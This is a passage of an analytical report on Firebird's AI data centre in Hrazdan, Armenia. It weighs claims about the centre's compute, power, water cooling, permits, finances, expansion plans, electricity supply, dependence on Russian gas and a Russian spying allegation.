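*Armenia as a Global AI Hub* (2026), from Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry, puts the data centre's computing power at up to 110.6 exaflops, or 110.6 billion billion operations a second. Divided among 6,144 GPUs, that is 18 petaflops each, which is NVIDIA's peak rating for arithmetic on four-bit numbers. Four-bit arithmetic is useful for running AI models but too coarse for most scientific simulation, and real workloads fall well short of the peak. The figure is not comparable with ordinary supercomputer rankings, which use 64-bit arithmetic.

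The ministry gives the centre's power as 18 MW, while Firebird's website gives 15 MW. ARKA's *Firebird launches AI factory in Armenia, but 300 MW remains a plan* (2026) cites an analysis by the technology publication TECHi suggesting that one figure may be for the computing equipment and the other for the whole site. That seems likely to me, since cooling and other overheads would then add 20% to the load, which is ordinary for a modern data centre. Firebird has not explained the difference.

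| Per GPU | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $73,200 (total of $450 million) | $81,400 (total of $500 million) |
| Power | 2.4 kilowatts (15 MW) | 2.9 kilowatts (18 MW) |

A B200 alone can draw about 1 kilowatt. The rest of the power covers the other parts of the servers, the network, cooling and spare capacity. The cost per GPU likewise includes the building and everything in it, so it is much higher than the price of a chip.

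It is also unclear how much of the equipment was working on opening day. TECHi pointed out that nobody had published the number of GPUs in commercial operation. In September Firebird said it had deployed all 6,144, according to Telecompaper's *Firebird raises investment estimate for 2nd phase of Armenia AI project*. Some of those GPUs may not be rented, and Firebird has released no figures on use.

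Some of the praise was exaggerated. When the state signed its computing contract, Lebaredian said the first phase would bring Armenia to the level of countries such as Germany, according to *Ministry of High-Tech Industry of the Republic of Armenia and Firebird AI* (2026). Germany's JUPITER supercomputer alone has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips, so the comparison could only hold per head of population.

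### Water

The opening "sparked serious public concern in Armenia", according to ARKA's *Does the Firebird AI factory threaten Armenia's water resources* (2026). Much of it was about water, and Firebird has a good answer to that concern.

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, which they then have to replace. Rogers cites a United Nations estimate that such a centre can use up to 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt. At that rate, the half a million gallons a day that Eurasianet estimated and Epress.am repeated would supply an evaporative centre of about 27 MW. The estimate is therefore not absurd for a site of roughly this size, but it is based on the wrong kind of cooling.

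In Hrazdan's closed loop, water carries heat from the servers to outdoor coolers, which release the heat into the air. The ministry says the loop's 150 tons of water need changing only once every few years. Eurasianet's estimate of daily water use is more than twelve times that amount. By Rogers' figure for household use, two Armenians use 150 tons a year.

Harut Martirosyan, Firebird's chief technology officer, told Rogers that the same 150 tons of water would be enough after the expansion. This is hard to believe, since a much larger site needs more pipes and more water to fill them, but even twenty times as much would be only what about 44 people use in a year. The expansion would also use dry cooling and would not consume water constantly, according to the Russian version of ARKA's water article, *Угрожает ли AI-фабрика Firebird водным ресурсам Армении* (2026).

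These figures come from Firebird and the ministry, and nobody independent has published measurements. But the design is common and Vertiv's equipment is consistent with it. Cooling without evaporation generally uses more electricity, especially in hot weather.

### Permits

Firebird's answer on permits is weaker. The centre was running eight months after Epress.am reported the missing documents and hearings. Local activists told Rogers they had learned of the plans from the news, though most of them support the project. Movses Manukyan of the Healthy Hrazdan initiative hopes it will bring skilled workers to the town and would like to help monitor its effects. Another activist, Arsen Arsenyan, said that approval for such a project usually takes much longer and that there seemed to be "a big incentive" to finish.

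Firebird filed an environmental impact assessment for the expansion on 19 May 2026 and withdrew the application on 19 June. The environment ministry publicly confirmed both dates, but Rogers does not report the ministry giving a reason for the withdrawal. Firebird may have withdrawn the application because its plans had changed. In August it announced a larger expansion than the one it had described in February. On 1 September Rogers quoted Silvie Nshanyan, a sustainability consultant for the company, as saying permitting was "in process". There has been no public sign of a new filing since then.

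The withdrawal leaves the public without a completed assessment of a site that could become many times larger. It does not show that Firebird is avoiding scrutiny, as construction of the expansion is not due to start until 2027. Epress.am's other complaints also need an answer. They concern noise from backup generators and cooling fans, and servers that wear out within a few years and become toxic waste. Neither a closed water loop nor Firebird's promise to publish its carbon emissions every year addresses these problems.

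### Who will use it?

Firebird has named one commercial customer, the American AI search company Perplexity, which will use Hrazdan for its answer engine and AI agents. ARKA's *Firebird Launches AI Factory in Armenia* (2026) notes that the contract's volume and value are undisclosed. It is therefore unclear whether Perplexity is renting a few servers or most of the site.

Firebird's ability to repay its lenders depends on how much of the centre's capacity it rents out. Renting out every GPU all year at $4 an hour would bring in roughly $215 million. Repaying $360 million over five years, if that is the term, would take $72 million a year before interest. If the centre were one-third full, those repayments would use up all its revenue. If it were half full, it would have about $36 million a year left for interest, electricity, wages and other expenses.

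The Next Web asks why customers would send work to the Caucasus when they could find capacity that is cheaper or nearer. Distance hardly matters for some work. A company can train a model almost anywhere with a good connection, and even chatbot users may not notice a slightly longer delay. The better argument for Hrazdan is that capacity is scarce. Data centres in many Western countries are waiting for grid connections, and Armenia could offer 6,144 GPUs within months. That advantage will last only while capacity is short elsewhere. Firebird will also face competition in Armenia from Eleveight AI, which has its own project.

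Armenia's share of the capacity is less certain than the 20% promise suggests. An Investing.com report from the opening day, *Firebird opens region's largest AI Factory in Armenia, backed by Nvidia chipsets* (2026), says up to 90% will go to American and global companies. In September, Bloomberg again reported that one-fifth was for domestic use. These figures could both be true if 20% is a target and 10% is the minimum, but no published contract sets either. ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026) contrasts Armenia with the Gulf states, where most of the chips are meant for domestic needs.

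The direct benefit in jobs is modest. Tovmasyan and Abovyan report that more than 1,000 people worked on construction and that the centre will permanently employ about 100 specialists. That is roughly $5 million of investment per permanent job. They share Samvel Martirosyan's view that the larger gains depend on Armenians using the machines, and add that those gains also depend on Firebird reinvesting its revenue locally. They note that the public has not seen any terms requiring it to do so.

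Armenia also has a stake in the project's success through its banks. The interest on Firebird's loans stays in the country even when the customers are in San Francisco, but Armenia would also bear most of the losses on those loans if the data centre failed to attract customers.

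## Expansion plans, electricity and Russia's objections since August 2026

Firebird has revised Phase Two, its planned expansion in Armenia, several times since Vance's visit. The February version, which the headline of Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject* dates to 2026, was a $4 billion project with 50,000 GPUs. By late July the high-tech ministry expected total investment of about $5 billion, according to bne IntelliNews' *Armenia's $500mn AI data centre moves closer to completion* (2026). At the August opening, Firebird's target was 300 MW. Its founders presented the newest version in November at DigiConf, a technology conference, according to Amirzayan's *Firebird AI prévoit une contribution au PIB arménien pouvant atteindre 10 %* (2026).

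| Date (2026) | Cost | GPUs | Power | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $4 billion in total | About 50,000 in total | Not given | 2026 |
| July | About $5 billion in total | About 42,000 more | Not given | Not given |
| August | Not given | More than 70,000 | 300 MW | End of 2027 |
| September | $7–8 billion for Phase Two | 45,000 more, then a third phase | 400 MW at full size | 2027 |
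| November | About $8 billion | 45,000, plus 25,000 further "computing units" | Not given for Armenia | In service by end of 2027, fully running in 2028 |

The cost has doubled since February, while the number of GPUs has grown by less than half. Power capacity may explain this. Expanding from 18 MW to 300 MW for $8 billion would cost about $28 million per megawatt, as the first phase did, so the November price is believable if it covers all 300 MW. According to Telecompaper's September summary, however, the $7–8 billion pays only for 45,000 GPUs, and the third phase costs extra.

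The reported GPU counts also differ. The Next Web lists a second site with 75,000 Rubin GPUs on 125 MW and a third site of similar size, which would bring the total to about 156,000. PAN.am gives "more than 100,000" for the finished project. A Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, and NVIDIA has sometimes counted each piece as a GPU. Halving the Rubin figures would bring the total to about 81,000, much closer to "more than 70,000", but Firebird has not explained how it counts.

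### What Firebird has in hand

Firebird's US licences cover about 47,000 GPUs, so at least 23,000 of the planned 70,000 have no publicly known licence. That number is higher if Firebird wants Rubin chips instead of some of the licensed GB300s.

Nobody has announced a loan for the expansion. Even if NVIDIA put in $1 billion, Firebird would still have to find about $7 billion.

Accounts conflict on whether construction has begun. The founders said in November that it had, and according to PAN.am's summary, Bloomberg reported that it began in August. But Rogers reported on 1 September that construction would begin in 2027, and Firebird withdrew its environmental impact assessment in June. Contractors may have started preparing the ground. There is no public sign that Firebird has a permit for the full expansion.

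Firebird's target of 300 MW by the end of 2027 looks very hard to meet. It built its first 18 MW in just over six months, about 3 MW a month, and would have to add nearly 22 MW a month from December 2026. It can build eight data centres in parallel, but it also needs the chips, money and grid connections to arrive in time.

The founders also told the conference that the complex could add 8–10% to Armenia's GDP of roughly $27 billion, or $2.2–2.7 billion a year. Renting out 70,000 GPUs around the clock at $4 an hour would bring in about $2.5 billion, so the founders seem to assume that nearly every GPU will be rented all the time. The estimate is also a poor guide to Armenian incomes, because GDP includes profits that go to foreign shareholders and revenue that Firebird needs to pay for American chips.

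### The "top five" claim

Firebird had claimed a top-five GPU cluster, but in April Lebaredian applied the ranking to countries instead. Armenpress quotes him as saying that Armenia would be in the top five by the end of the year "not per capita, but in total number of GPUs". Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry was still using the phrase in June.

Neither version is correct. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 GPUs in its Memphis cluster in 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were also running or building clusters of well over 50,000 GPUs. The largest American sites are now designed for a gigawatt or more, over three times the capacity Firebird plans for the end of 2027.

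In 2025 NVIDIA announced plans for more than 250,000 GPUs in South Korea and up to 120,000 in the United Kingdom. The United States and China are far ahead of both, and the Gulf states also have very large projects. Lebaredian's forecast also depended on Phase Two launching in 2026, which has not happened. At the start of December, Armenia has about 6,000 Firebird GPUs. Firebird's more modest claim, that Hrazdan will be among the largest clusters in Europe, is plausible if it builds the 300 MW.

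### The electricity sum

A data centre that draws a constant 1 MW uses 8.76 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. Armenia generated 10,010 GWh in 2025, according to official statistics in ARKA's *In 2025, Armenia generated over 10 billion kWh of electricity* (2026). Consumption is lower because Armenia exports some electricity and loses some on the way to customers. It was 6,700 GWh in 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Armenia*.

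| Constant load | Use per year | Share of 2025 generation | Share of 2023 consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 MW | 158 GWh | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 100 MW | 876 GWh | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| 300 MW | 2,628 GWh | 26.3% | 39.2% |
| 400 MW | 3,504 GWh | 35.0% | 52.3% |

Real use would be somewhat lower, as data centres rarely draw their maximum all year.

Published estimates say a 100 MW centre would use between 3% and 13% of Armenia's electricity. The 13% figure is right as a share of 2023 consumption. The 3% figure cannot be right for a centre running at full load, because Armenia would have to generate almost three times as much electricity as it does for that to be true. It may instead be a share of the total capacity of the country's power stations, many of which stand idle much of the time.

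Firebird's Harut Martirosyan told Rogers that the finished project would use about 35% of Armenia's "total energy". That matches 400 MW as a share of the country's 2025 electricity generation, but 400 MW is about half of the electricity Armenians consume.

Rogers compares Armenia with Ireland, where nearly 90 data centres use 23% of the electricity. A recent UN report called Ireland a "cautionary tale". At 300 MW, Firebird alone would use a larger share of Armenia's electricity.

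### Is there a surplus?

"The excess in energy is driving the investment," Martirosyan told Rogers. He added that Armenia would still have room for another data centre half the size of the second phase.

Armenia does have some spare electricity. It exports about 1,500 GWh a year, and its power stations often have to cut output when the transmission lines are full. Ara Marjanyan, an energy expert with the United Nations Development Programme, told Rogers that the generating capacity Armenia built in Soviet times to supply its neighbours is still "completely operational". But ending all exports would free only enough electricity for a constant load of 171 MW. The rest would have to come from stations that now run below capacity, mostly by burning more gas.

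Pashinyan has become more cautious. In 2025 he assured his cabinet that Armenia could supply up to 100 MW. In June 2026 he told parliament that a year or eighteen months earlier Armenia had a significant electricity surplus and needed ways to use it. According to Armenpress, he said the country already has to plan new generating capacity because of the growth of AI factories, including Firebird's and Eleveight AI's site in the settlement of Gagarin.

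Marjanyan also warned Rogers that new demand could come from sources other than data centres. In January, Pashinyan announced plans to synchronise the Armenian and Azerbaijani grids as part of the American-backed transit route through southern Armenia. Exporting more electricity to Azerbaijan would be good for relations between the two countries, but Armenia could not also sell that electricity to Firebird.

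### Where the power would come from

Firebird chose the town of Hrazdan partly for its gas plant, which is close to the data centre. The plant's ownership is awkward for a project meant to bring Armenia closer to the United States. Rogers reports that the Russian state gas company Gazprom owns the plant jointly with Samvel Karapetyan, a Russian-Armenian billionaire who opposes Pashinyan.

Armenia already burns more gas when its other sources of electricity fall short. In the first quarter of 2026, hydropower fell by 34% and output from gas-fired thermal plants rose by 45%, according to ARKA's *In Armenia, electricity generation increased by 7.3% in the first quarter* (2026). The country's only nuclear reactor then generated almost nothing for four months, probably because of the modernisation work meant to extend its life. It had produced 936.9 GWh by the end of March and only 939.5 GWh by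 the end of July, according to statistics in ARKA's *Electricity generation in Armenia increased by 9.4% over the first seven months* (2026). Thermal plants supplied 41% of Armenia's electricity from January to July, up from 34% in 2025.

If gas alone supplied 300 MW, thermal generation would have to rise by 78% from its 2025 level. Generating that power at 50% efficiency would burn roughly half a billion cubic metres of gas a year and emit about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

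Lebaredian said in 2025 that the power would come from the surplus of the nuclear plant at Metsamor, which dates from the 1970s. That might have been enough for the first phase. At 300 MW, the data centre would need 90% as much electricity a year as the reactor produced in 2025, and Armenia already uses that electricity for other things. Weiss (2026), in *Data, Deterrence, Dependence*, a risk analysis for the Caspian Policy Center, notes that Russia supplies the plant's fuel and manages many of its operations. Firebird would therefore still depend on Russia if it replaced gas with nuclear power, at least for now.

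Armenia wants to build a small modular reactor, a nuclear plant with many factory-made parts. It signed a nuclear energy agreement with the United States in February 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Armenia*, while Rosatom, Russia's nuclear company, also offered to cooperate. Any new reactor will take years to build, so it will not help meet a 2027 deadline.

Solar is growing fastest and does not depend on Russian fuel. It produced 1,627 GWh in 2025, two-thirds more than the year before, but still well short of the 2,628 GWh Firebird would need. A data centre also runs at night and in winter. "Data centers need guaranteed power which solar energy unfortunately cannot provide," Marjanyan told Rogers. Batteries could store some daytime power for the evening, but storing enough summer power for winter is much harder. Pashinyan says the European Union has offered faster support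 for energy storage.

Firebird is probably right that Armenia can power the existing centre, and perhaps a few more like it, without much trouble. To supply 300 MW, Armenia would in practice have to burn a lot more gas, export less electricity, or both. Neither Firebird nor the government has published a plan showing how much of each they expect.

### Russian gas as leverage

Russia supplied 85% of Armenia's gas in 2025, according to PISM, the Polish Institute of International Affairs, and Gazprom's Armenian subsidiary has a monopoly on importing it. The border price has been $165 per 1,000 cubic metres since 2019, and current agreements keep it there until the end of 2031, according to ARKA's *Russian Minister Doubts Armenia Will Receive Comparable Gas Prices*. The Kremlin calls the price "more than preferential". PISM describes it as more than twice the market value, which is hard to reconcile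 with the considerably higher prices European buyers paid in 2025.

In May 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, warned that Armenia could lose this price if it turned away from integration with Russia, according to IENE's *Russia Says Armenia Could Lose Cheap Gas If It Turns Away* (2026). Russia's economy minister has also said that Armenia is unlikely to get such terms outside the Eurasian Economic Union, and that its economy relies heavily on the union as a market. Both were responding to Armenia's political turn towards the West. Peskov spoke before the data centre opened.

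Armenia's infrastructure minister said a letter from Russia left open the possibility of a gas price rise, according to ARKA's November article *Letter from Russia leaves open the possibility of a gas price hike*. Gazprom Armenia described deliveries as normal at the start of November (Amirzayan (2026), *Les livraisons de gaz de la Russie à l'Arménie se poursuivent normalement*). The Armenian regulator expects no increase in gas tariffs before March 2027, barring exceptional circumstances, according to ARKA's *Natural gas prices in Armenia are not expected to increase*. On 3 December Pashinyan said gas prices had not come up in his talks with the Russians, ARKA reports.

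A higher gas price would hurt ordinary Armenians more than Firebird. The gas for a constant 300 MW would cost about $87 million a year at the border. If Russia doubled the price, the extra $87 million would be less than 4% of the revenue from 70,000 fully rented GPUs. Households heat and cook with the same gas, and a higher price could also raise their electricity bills, as PAN.am's *Armenia receives no Gazprom notice on gas price increase, regulator says* points out. The government might then have to explain why it was encouraging such a large new user.

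An interruption would be much worse for Firebird. Weiss, writing when the project's reported size was 100 MW, argues that even slight Russian interference with energy could be a serious vulnerability. The other dangers Weiss describes are less convincing or less specific to Armenia. Weiss's warning about water uses the half-million-gallon estimate, which does not fit Hrazdan's closed cooling loop. Theft of GPUs would be difficult at a single, closely watched site. Cyberattacks are a real risk, but Russian hackers can attack data centres anywhere.

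### The spying allegation

Russia's most direct objection came on 8 October 2026 from Alexei Shevtsov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. He said that centres like Firebird's "could be used" for analysis and intelligence work on behalf of Western agencies, against Russia, Iran and countries in the South Caucasus and Central Asia. He also argued that because Firebird is subject to American law, US intelligence agencies could access all the data on its servers without Armenia's consent. The Russian state broadcaster's website published his remarks (Feshchuk (2026), in *Спецслужбы Запада могут использовать дата-центр в Армении, заявил Совбез РФ*).

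Firebird replied that the claims had "no factual basis". It pointed to the civilian-use condition in its export licence and said the location of a computing service does not determine what people use it for. David Tadevosyan, who now heads the high-tech ministry, had dismissed similar claims on Russian television as unserious, according to PAN.am.

Shevtsov gave no evidence of spying in the published remarks. A data centre processes the data its customers send it rather than intercepting communications. American agencies have far more computing power at home, and it would be strange for them to move secret work to a commercial building that depends on Russian gas. A government contractor could still rent some GPUs in Hrazdan, though the civilian-use condition should prevent it.

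The legal point is stronger. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities require American cloud companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Investigators generally need a warrant from a US judge to get the content of someone's files. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lapses unless Congress renews it, goes further. It allows intelligence agencies to target foreigners outside the United States without an individual warrant and to compel American communications providers to help. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider in a way that can include data-centre operators.

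Shevtsov is right that US jurisdiction can extend to an American company's operations in Armenia, and that the Armenian government would not necessarily have a say. But he goes too far in saying that the agencies could get all the data, because both laws require a legal process and a target, and Firebird can only hand over what it can access. If customers encrypt their stored files and keep the keys, Firebird may have little readable data to give, though data is harder to protect while a GPU is processing it. Armenian institutions face much the same risk when they use Microsoft's or Google's cloud.

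The risk also depends on what data Armenians put there. The state's computing contract is for start-ups, universities and researchers, and there is no public evidence that ministries plan to keep citizens' records in Hrazdan. If they do, they should first settle who holds the encryption keys.

Moscow has reason to see the project as political even if the spying claim is weak. According to PAN.am's summary, people involved in the peace talks between Armenia and Azerbaijan told Bloomberg that Trump's team had promised to authorise NVIDIA exports to help the negotiations.

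### Plans abroad

At the August opening, Yesayan said that Firebird aimed for roughly 2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity worldwide in "the next 2 years or so", according to NVIDIA. In November, Hovaghimian put the total capacity of the company's projects worldwide at about 500 MW. The first figure may be a long-term goal and the second the capacity of the projects Firebird has announced. If so, Firebird has announced about a quarter of its goal and is running less than 1% of it.

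Firebird's largest foreign project is in Kazakhstan, at about $6 billion. At the first phase's cost per megawatt, that would buy roughly 210 MW. Together with Armenia's 300 MW, that makes a little over 500 MW, which leaves almost no room for the project Firebird has announced in Argentina. Argentina's share may be small, or the company may expect to build more cheaply. Kazakhstan is in the same US export-control groups as Armenia, so Firebird will need a licence for advanced chips there too.

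Hovaghimian also said that Firebird had talked to representatives of 48 countries, and that he and Yesayan had travelled to many of them, including Tunisia and Paraguay. He wants to keep a few companies from controlling AI. At about $28 million per megawatt, 2 GW would cost around $56 billion, more than 100 times what Firebird has spent on the one data centre it has built.
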